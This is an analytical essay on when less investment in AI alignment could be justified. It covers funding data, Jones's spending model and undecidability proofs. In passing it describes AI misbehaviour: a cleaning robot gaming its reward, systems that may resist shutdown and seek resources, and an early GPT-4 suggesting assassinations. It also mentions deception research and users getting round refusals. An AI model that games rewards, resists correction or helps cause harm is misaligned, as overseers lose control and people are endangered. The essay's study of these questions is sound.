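# Conditions under which investing less in AI alignment would be justified

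## The case for alignment research and the premises it depends on

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. This takes work even for a simple machine. Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot vacuum cleaner by rewarding it for every gram of dirt it picks up. A robot that tips out its dust bin and sucks up the same dirt again will get more reward than one that cleans the room and stops, so training will favour tipping out the bin. The robot has not malfunctioned; the manufacturer wanted a clean floor but rewarded picking up dirt, which usually goes along with one.

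The owner of such a robot sees the mess and complains, and the manufacturer changes the reward. Arguments about how much to invest in alignment are largely about whether people would still be able to notice and correct problems this way in far more capable systems, and whether research could help if they couldn't.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers build chatbots on such models. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal, such as finding a fault in a large piece of software, repairing it and testing the repair. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run in a loop. A non-agentic model answers or predicts but does not pursue goals of its own or act in the world. Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research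 that produces better AI systems. General alignment is alignment that holds for any sufficiently capable system across open-ended use, rather than for one system doing one narrow task.

### Four premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that AI poses such a risk before turning to its critics. People find it hard to specify what they want from an AI system. Whatever goal the system ends up with, it will be helped by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping that goal unchanged, which philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that can improve its own intelligence might then enter a cycle in which each gain makes the next one easier, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. When people discover that the system is not doing what they meant and try to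 shut it down or change its goal, it may resist. If it has become much more capable than they are, they may not get a second attempt.

So far this is an argument for worry. It becomes an argument for paying researchers only with a further step, which Swoboda and colleagues had no need of, since their subject is the risk and not the budget. With that step added, the case for investing rests on four premises:

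1. Advanced AI systems will be goal-directed: they will select actions for their effect on some outcome, and will not merely answer questions.
2. They will not be aligned by default, that is, as a by-product of ordinary commercial development.
3. They may gain capability faster than people can find and correct mistakes.
4. Research can change the outcome.

Premise 3 says "may" because a funder does not have to expect a sudden leap in order to pay for protection against one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. The survey asked some of them about a strong version of the premise, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 9% thought the argument "quite likely" to be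 broadly correct and another 20% thought it "likely", according to the summary in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. These respondents are a minority, but there are far too many of them for a funder to treat the possibility as negligible.

The available evidence for premise 4 is mostly judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective mitigation, their estimates fell for every category but stayed above 10% for five. The experts evidently believe that effort helps, but not enough. However, the study's threshold for a catastrophe includes losses of $100 billion,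 far short of human extinction, and the categories range from privacy to weapons, so much of the mitigation they had in mind cannot have been alignment research. The study supports premise 4 for safety effort in general but provides little evidence about alignment in particular.

### Where the three conditions bite

If general alignment is impossible, premise 4 fails for research that aims to achieve it. This would be a poor reason to worry less about AI, because the other three premises would still hold and the danger would be as large as before, with one fewer remedy available.

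If language models that do not act as agents could be both safe and broadly useful, premise 1 would fail, or at least nobody would have to build what it describes. The models would need to be both, because developers would still have a strong incentive to build agents if a safe model could not do most of what people want from them.

If self-improvement is slow, premise 3 is false. The systems might still pursue the wrong goals, but people would have time to observe one generation's failures before the next arrived, as the vacuum cleaner's manufacturer does.

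None of the three conditions addresses premise 2. The belief that alignment will be easy is a separate objection, which the *List of arguments against working on AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki files under "safety by default". The argument is that engineers already work hard to keep bridges from falling down, and AI developers will do the same for their products. The three conditions also don't eliminate the risk of misuse, which Swoboda and colleagues treat as a separate route to catastrophe, because a system that faithfully does what its user intends is still dangerous if the user intends to make a pathogen.

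### Three things that "less" can mean

A funder might invest less in alignment in order to spend less on AI risk overall and use the money for something else. Some critics favor this for reasons unrelated to the four premises. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for one of this argument's main causal claims, that such talk has driven up hype and investment. The release of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply. The underlying point about opportunity cost still holds, because money spent on alignment can't be spent on anything else.

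Investing less now can also mean investing later. This year's budget might shrink while the total over twenty years stays the same or grows. The usual reason for waiting is that researchers will learn more once they can test their methods on more advanced systems. But a field that lets its specialists go cannot quickly hire them back, so postponement makes sense only for someone fairly confident that there is enough time.

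The remaining possibility is to spend less on alignment and the same or more on other ways of reducing the risk. Some money already goes to measures that don't require solving alignment. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The fund has also announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security.

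Each condition seems to support a different way of investing less in alignment. An impossibility result suggests shifting money to other work, and slow self-improvement suggests spending it later. Safe and useful non-agentic models are the most likely of the three to justify a smaller total, although keeping agents off the market might still require funding. These pairings are only a starting point, because the size of any cut also depends on the value of additional research, which a spending model would have to estimate.

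### What would have changed one researcher's mind

In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered a forum question about what evidence would persuade him that further safety work had low value compared with other things. He warned that many of his views differed from his coworkers'. His answer is useful because he had a stake in the work and still tried to say when it should stop.

He listed several situations. Somebody might already have built superintelligence, which would make the question moot. There might already be clear, competitive plans for aligning even superintelligent systems, which the leading projects could easily adopt. AI systems might already be at least as well placed as humans to do the research. The rest of the world might be about to do enough of it anyway, because alignment is easy, because companies cannot improve capabilities without solving it, because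 people are more reasonable than he supposed, or because a run of bad but survivable accidents would come first. Something else might transform the world before AI did, or another problem might matter more.

About half of these come with a usable test. He would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought there was less than a 30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) within 50 years. He was much less sure what would convince him that alignment was solved, and compared it to being convinced that an operating system is secure. He could imagine an elegant theory of intelligence that included a solution to alignment. He found it easier to imagine a solution to choosing the right objective than to getting a trained system to adopt that objective. Without such a theory, he would defer to people he respected and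 stop if enough of them thought the problem was solved. He said agreement among Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei would be enough.

By September 2026 that test was not met. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Soares called human extinction the most likely outcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Yudkowsky's position as being that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI by present methods. The test requires all four to agree, so Amodei's opinion does not change the result.

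The test is demanding, though, and perhaps lopsided. Shlegeris admitted that he had picked people he knew, and two of the four are among the most pessimistic people in the debate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. Even someone who disagrees with her about the predictions might want a criterion that depends less on who is asked.

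Nearly everything on the list is either good news or news that would make the work redundant. It omits the possibility that alignment is impossible, although the wiki includes the related "doomer" argument that the situation is too far gone for work to help. The list covers slow self-improvement only indirectly, through long timelines. Its point about humans losing their advantage suggests that fast self-improvement could also be a reason to fund fewer human researchers, because AI systems good enough to speed up AI research might be good enough to do alignment research too.

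### How much the world invests now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the most careful public headcount, but it is still rough. It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the 2022 estimate. The analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the present count might be too low by 50–100%. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary source from the EA Crux Project, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers in academia and the large companies.

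Data on the companies themselves are more limited. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson's count probably defines "safety" differently from the count of 600, since together they would put more than half of all technical safety researchers in four companies. The word can cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy. Publications are also hard to compare. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort research outputs by title, and cautions that Google DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to the blog posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

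Philanthropic money is better documented, and it is growing fast. Manifund's bulletin, in its edition of 1 November 2026, gives these figures:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
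| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but neither sum is very reliable. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not just AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people, and as of November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the total pays for alignment research, in the sense of making systems pursue what people intend. The nearest figure is the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and building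 up the field combined.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that combines public money with support from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, among others.

Larger sums may be coming. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) models a possible "funding shock", starting from another analyst's estimate of $37–100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending on all causes. He asks how much of that money could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. If money on that scale arrived, many funders would in practice be choosing how quickly to expand, and investing "less" would mean spending less than they could afford.

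### What AI researchers say about priority

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers whether work on minimising the risks of AI should have more priority. In 2016, 49% said it should, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. By 2023 the share was 70%, and a third of respondents wanted "much more" priority, over twice the share who wanted that in 2016. The latest survey was published in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. In that survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Most of the increase had therefore happened by 2023.

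That majority is limited evidence for spending more on alignment now. The organisers invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the sample. The question covered all safety research, and respondents were more worried about other problems than about alignment: 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-assisted misinformation, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Many who wanted more safety research may not have wanted slower AI development. Asked about the best global pace over the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Respondents were also judging research levels in 2024. If Manifund's figures are even roughly right, philanthropic funding has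 grown severalfold since then, and some respondents may now have the increase they wanted.

Respondents to the same survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which is well above Shlegeris's threshold of a 30% chance within 50 years. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098, and one can't tell from that figure alone whether the chance within 50 years is above 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the previous round, and adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Anyone who wants to postpone spending because of expert timelines has to say which of the two answers is more reliable.

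## How much alignment research is worth paying for

Whether any of the three conditions justifies a smaller budget depends on what the money buys. Economists reason that a society should keep spending to lower a risk until the last dollar spent on safety is worth no more than the dollar of consumption it displaces. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so he asks whether comparable spending would be worthwhile.

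### Jones's model

One representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. A catastrophe that kills everyone may happen once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction the person gets from consuming c, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction if everyone spends x on mitigation. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if no catastrophe happens, and β is a discount factor that makes the future count for slightly less than the present.

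Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk in this way:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. φ is the mitigable share, the fraction of that risk which unlimited spending would remove. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and α measures how quickly total spending works. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever mitigable risk is left, so the first dollar does the most good and later ones do less and less.

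Few people have any intuition about α, so Jones calculates it from ξ, the share of the mitigable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would remove. The two are related by αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ). If ξ is one half and the period T is ten years, αN is 6.93.

At the best level of spending, one more unit of consumption is worth exactly as much as one more unit of mitigation. This is the first-order condition:

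u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

The left side is the value of a little more consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that a little more mitigation brings, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Putting the risk function into the condition gives

exp(αNx) = αN · φδ₀ · βV/u′(c).

As x rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, because the more consumption people have already given up, the more they miss the next unit. The two sides are therefore equal at no more than one level of spending.

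In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US regulators do, which is about 180 years of average consumption. After ten years have passed and he has discounted the remainder, about 122 years' worth is left. He gives no weight to future generations. The optimum is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

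| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| One fifth of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% |
| Spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% |
| Spending is more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Both rows on effectiveness are below the baseline, because ineffective spending isn't worth much and very effective spending soon leaves little to do. Evidence that research is very effective can therefore be a reason to spend less.

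Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, and in 65% it was to spend at least 1%. The 65% figure is the basis for the abstract's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios Jones considers.

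### Where spending falls to zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it brings. At x = 0 the exponential term equals 1 and the person consumes the whole income, so the condition for zero is

αN · φδ₀ · βV/u′(y) < 1.

With Jones's other baseline values this becomes φδ₀ < 1/(6.93 × 122), or about 0.12%. If the risk is 1%, spending falls to zero once less than about 12% of it is mitigable. If half the risk is mitigable, it falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24%. (Jones himself uses the approximation αN ≈ ξT, which puts the threshold nearer 0.16%.)

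Spending nothing can be optimal when just one factor is small, because the condition depends on a product. He describes these cases more narrowly, as ones that combine a low risk with an ineffective technology for reducing it. In his own examples, however, cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline value, or the risk to a tenth, makes zero spending optimal with everything else unchanged.

The same condition applies to doubt about whether research works at all. Suppose a reader assigns probability q to spending achieving nothing, and otherwise accepts Jones's values. The expected benefit of the first dollar is then multiplied by 1 − q, so spending nothing is optimal when (1 − q)φδ₀ is below 0.12%. For that to hold, q has to exceed about 76% at a 1% risk and about 98% at a 10% risk. On these numbers, a person could be fairly sure that alignment research is hopeless and still want to fund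 some of it.

### Counting all ten years of the cost

Those thresholds are probably too low by a factor of about ten. On Jones's own figures, eliminating the mitigable half of a 1% risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes two thirds of that mitigable risk, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The cost exceeds the benefit, so 15.8% can't be the optimum.

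The problem seems to be mismatched units. The March 2025 version of the paper uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but its first-order condition weighs the benefit against the loss of only one year's consumption. Jones's opening back-of-the-envelope calculation does spread the cost properly. It values avoiding a 1% risk at about $100,000 a person, or about 5% of GDP a year over two decades. That figure is a ceiling because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk.

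Charging for all ten years multiplies the left side of the first-order condition by ten. The threshold for φδ₀ rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the baseline value of 0.5% falls below it, so the best choice in the baseline is to spend nothing. Jones's results then apply to risks ten times as large as the ones he attached to them:

| Risk with no spending | Optimal share, Jones's condition | Optimal share, ten years charged | q at which zero is optimal, Jones's condition | q at which zero is optimal, ten years charged |
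|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% | 76% | any |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% | 95% | 53% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% | 98% | 76% |

The correction weakens the claim that even a 1% risk justifies very large spending, at least for someone who cares only about people alive now. It weakens the case much less for a reader who thinks the risk is 5% or 10%, the median answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues that Jones cites. Those respondents weren't asked about the next ten years, so their answers can't be used directly as δ₀. Giving weight to one future generation, as Jones does in a variant, would bring the optimum at a 1% risk back to between 3% and 5% of GDP.

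A result of zero also doesn't mean that present budgets are too large. One per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion, more than a hundred times the $1.85 billion or so that philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026. A decade of giving at that rate would cost $18.5 billion. If the risk is 1% and half of it is mitigable, removing that half would be worth about $11.5 trillion to the US population alone. The giving therefore pays for itself if it removes about one six-hundredth of the mitigable risk. Under Jones's baseline α, it would remove a little over a quarter of the mitigable risk.

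So at present budgets, the answer depends on whether early money works about four times as well as he assumes. It might well, since funders can pick the best projects first. But α is a guess, because no one has ever spent a year's GDP on AI risk. To keep the equations tractable, he also assumes that the first billion dollars is proportionally as effective as the thousandth. Evidence about how hard alignment has been in practice would be a better guide, though it is hard to convert into a value of α.

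The model also combines spending on every way of reducing the risk. Jones mentions both a virus made by people with AI help and a superintelligence that escapes control, and the spending he calls x could go to vaccines or data centre inspections as easily as to alignment research. We therefore can't tell from an optimum of 8% of GDP for mitigation how much should go to alignment.

### The three conditions as changes to the model

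If general alignment is impossible, the mitigable share for research aimed at it is zero, and so is the right budget for that research. The φ in Jones's equation falls by less, because it loses only the part of the risk that alignment alone could have removed. If other measures can remove some of the same risk, φ may hardly fall at all. A finding that alignment is possible but very difficult would lower α instead. A smaller φ always reduces the right amount of spending, but a smaller α can raise it, as happens in the first table when ξ falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

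Safe and useful non-agentic models would lower the risk, δ₀, if developers used them instead of agents. Halving this risk roughly halves optimal spending in the middle of the range and reduces it to zero near the threshold. This is the only condition that makes mitigation as a whole less valuable without also making it less effective.

If AI improves itself slowly, the period T is longer. When the cost is counted in every year and the risk is 10%, lengthening T from 10 to 20 years lowers the optimal share from 15.8% of GDP a year to about 6%. Total spending also falls, from 1.6 years' GDP to 1.2, but mainly because the representative forty-year-old will have fewer years left to lose by then. Jones has the person choose a single share, x, for the whole period, so a funder can't use the model to decide whether to spend early or late.

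### Work that developers would pay for anyway

Jones's optimum is for total spending from all sources. A foundation or government needs to know what its own money would add, which depends on what AI companies would do without it.

AI companies would do a good deal of alignment research without outside funding. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a system which does what its developer intends is a better product. The same techniques often make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers have used it to make models better at summarising text and to make them decline dangerous requests. A grant for such work may only replace money that a company would have spent.

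Guest and his coauthors give three reasons why companies would still neglect the alignment work that matters most for catastrophic risk. Competition pushes them to put their resources into getting ahead. Customers and investors can tell when a model becomes more useful much more easily than when it becomes less dangerous. And a company collects much of the profit from its systems but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Guest and his coauthors advise public-interest funders to choose projects that reduce risk a lot relative to how much they improve the product, such as research on detecting deception, or deliberately building small misaligned models to study how they fail.

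That advice is from 2023, and the boundary has moved since. Anthropic has had AI agents search for training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. It reports that the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic was evaluating its own work, on failures it chose, but the example means a donor can't assume that companies will ignore a topic just because it has little commercial value. If the approach works more widely, it would also raise α, since each dollar would buy more research.

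To include displacement in the spending model, let k be the fraction of funded work that would have happened anyway. Only 1 − k of each dollar then counts, and the threshold for the mitigable risk, φδ₀, rises from 1.2% to 1.2%/(1 − k). If half the work is displaced, the mitigable risk has to be about 2.4% before the first outside dollar is worth spending. Because k varies so much between projects, the right response to a high k is usually to fund different ones. A high k justifies cutting the total only when a funder has run out of projects that companies neglect.

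### Research that adds to the danger

Some alignment work makes AI more capable as well as safer, and Guest and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A more useful model earns more revenue, which the developer can spend on training the next one. The more useful model also helps the developer's engineers with their own research. Insights from alignment research can accidentally help capability research. For example, a group that increased how much text a model can take in at once credited earlier work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental insights matter little, because so many people already work on capability directly. Researchers who want to build more capable systems may also describe their projects as safety work to get funding.

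In Jones's terms, a project of this kind lowers the mitigable part of the risk and raises δ₀. If it removes a fraction a of the mitigable risk and raises the whole risk by a fraction b, it helps only when aφ exceeds b. If half the risk is mitigable (φ = 0.5), a project that removes 2% of the mitigable part does net harm if it also speeds up capability enough to raise the total risk by more than 1%. A lower φ makes this test harder to pass, so someone who doubts that alignment is achievable should worry more about spillovers than an optimist does.

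Partial progress on alignment can be dangerous, because a somewhat better aligned system may be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too risky for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. They propose regulation that can block such a release. This regulation costs money that doesn't go to alignment research.

Alignment with a user can also make misuse easier. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training the model to refuse harmful requests. When a tester playing an anti-AI radical asked this early version how to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them.

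Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, extend the worry to governments and AI companies. They argue that the methods which stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb work equally well for censorship. The paper won an award for outstanding position papers at the machine-learning conference ICML, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). They describe the stages at which a developer can shape a model. Before training, it can filter the data, which changes what the model knows but takes enormous resources. After that, it can train the model to prefer some answers and refuse others. Once the model is in use, it can add hidden instructions, which is quick and takes few resources.

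Chinese companies reportedly filter training data by political keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, which later promoted his political claims.

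Ball and Hackemann say they don't want alignment research to stop. Their cases also provide little evidence about the effect of the next dollar, because keyword filters and hidden instructions are old, simple tools that a censor would have without any new research. Research that makes refusals harder to get around is more open to this kind of misuse. Users can now often get past a trained refusal, and a technique that stops them from getting bomb recipes would also stop them from getting banned history. δ(x) doesn't include this harm, since censorship is not extinction, so a funder would have to weigh it separately. The same funder could also pay for research on one of the remedies Ball and Hackemann propose, better auditing of what a model has been aligned to.

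### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

Jones assumes that the money for mitigation comes out of consumption in general. Inside an AI company, a large part of the cost is computing power, and the company can divert more of it to safety from serving customers or from the research that makes its models more capable.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a prior question, how much risk a society should accept for the sake of faster growth. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an economy run by AI that might grow at 30%. With some probability the AI turns out to be misaligned at once and everyone dies. At a 3% discount rate and a middling aversion to risk, the planner accepts the gamble only if that probability is at most about 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a probability.)

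The extinction risk the planner would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient θ. The acceptable risk is 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and only about 0.001% at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most empirical estimates support, and conclude that the world is investing far too little in alignment research. The low tolerance for risk at these values is a good argument that removing the risk would be worth a lot, but it doesn't show how much of the risk research would remove. A planner who expected research to remove very little could conclude from the same numbers that not building the system is better than spending more on research. Growiec and Prettner compare building such an AI with doing without it, so their results give no reason to prefer one source of compute over the other.

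*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines that choice. Its model follows one company through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At the start, half the company's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The chance of losing control of AI starts at 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A regulator wants more safety compute but caps the share of service customers may lose over the period, at 11.5% in the main case.

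If the compute for alignment research is taken from customers, they get less service, but capability advances on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, although the company is also exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. Customers still lose out, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research is finished.

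Whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. If they could use more than about 63.5% of the company's total, delay hurts them a lot, so the safety compute should come from their share. Below that, some should come from capability research as well. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5% to about 15% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using most of the safety compute early lowers that chance to 51%.

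The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the value of extra service to customers falls off faster than Gan assumes, the compute for safety should always come from capability research. If that value falls off more slowly, the compute should come from customer service. A bigger safety budget also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, since each further cut hurts customers more. So does a research share that is already above 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, so under Gan's rule the compute would come from capability research. But the remaining 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

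If Gan is right about companies in this position, a larger safety effort need not reduce anyone's consumption today, and Jones's comparison of its cost with lost GDP is a poor guide to what it costs society. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, which would put some of the cost on these same companies.

Gan's results, like Jones's, depend on research being productive. He assumes safety research is productive enough that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. He then tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. Uncertainty about its productivity barely affects which rule a regulator should choose. Uncertainty about whether safety work also speeds up capability matters much more. It can raise the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9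 percentage points in the main case, because it changes how much safety the regulator can achieve.

In Gan's model, moving compute from capability research to safety research makes catastrophe more likely if the safety research teaches nobody anything, because the company passes through the same dangerous stages more slowly. This result assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability, for instance because an AI system still under control can help align its successors. Someone who believes alignment is impossible has no reason to accept that assumption, and without it, reaching the final level later could be very valuable.

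## What the impossibility proofs show

A mathematical proof would be the strongest reason to think general alignment is impossible, and several papers claim to have one. Most of them build on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the simpler question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that there is no such number.

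A halting checker would be a program that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether that program stops. Turing proved that nobody can write one. If a halting checker existed, we could write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Contrary would loop forever if the checker predicted that it stops, and stop if the checker predicted that it runs forever, so the checker would be wrong in either case. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

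### From halting to alignment

Now suppose somebody has written an alignment checker, which takes the code of any AI system and always answers correctly whether the system behaves acceptably on every input. To keep the example small, take email assistants, and let deleting the user's files be the only unacceptable thing they can do. The alignment checker would then give us a halting checker:

1. Take any program T whose halting is in question.
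2. Write an email assistant with T inside it. When the nth message arrives, the assistant runs T for n steps. If T has not finished by then, the assistant sends a polite reply. If T has finished, the assistant deletes the user's files.
3. Give the assistant's code to the alignment checker, without ever switching the assistant on.
4. If the checker answers "aligned", T never stops. If it answers "misaligned", T stops.

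This recipe works for every T, so an alignment checker could be used to build a halting checker. Since a halting checker is impossible, an alignment checker is impossible too. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the alignment checker would have to settle the conjecture to approve or reject an email program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem covers only behaviour. An algorithm can easily decide, for example, whether a program's code is longer than a hundred lines.

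Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that people have already specified what they want, as a program that judges whether each output is acceptable. They then imagine a system that contains an alignment checker, runs the checker on itself and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", much as Contrary does. No checker works for every system, even when human values have already been specified.

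### Four claims that people run together

People use these results to support four different claims:

1. No checker gives the right answer for every system.
2. Nobody can check this particular system.
3. No aligned system exists.
4. Nobody can build an aligned system.

The proofs establish only that no checker can give the right answer for every system. A cautious checker is still possible. For example, it could approve only those email assistants whose code contains no command for deleting files. Every assistant it approved would be safe, but it would wrongly reject some safe ones, including the Goldbach assistant if the conjecture is true.

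Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can check one particular system. An example is the problem of finding the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a given size that do stop. No algorithm can find it for every size. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) mention that the best known program with five internal states, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 rivals of the same size never stop. They conclude that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved the remaining cases and proved that the 1989 program is the busy beaver for its size, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

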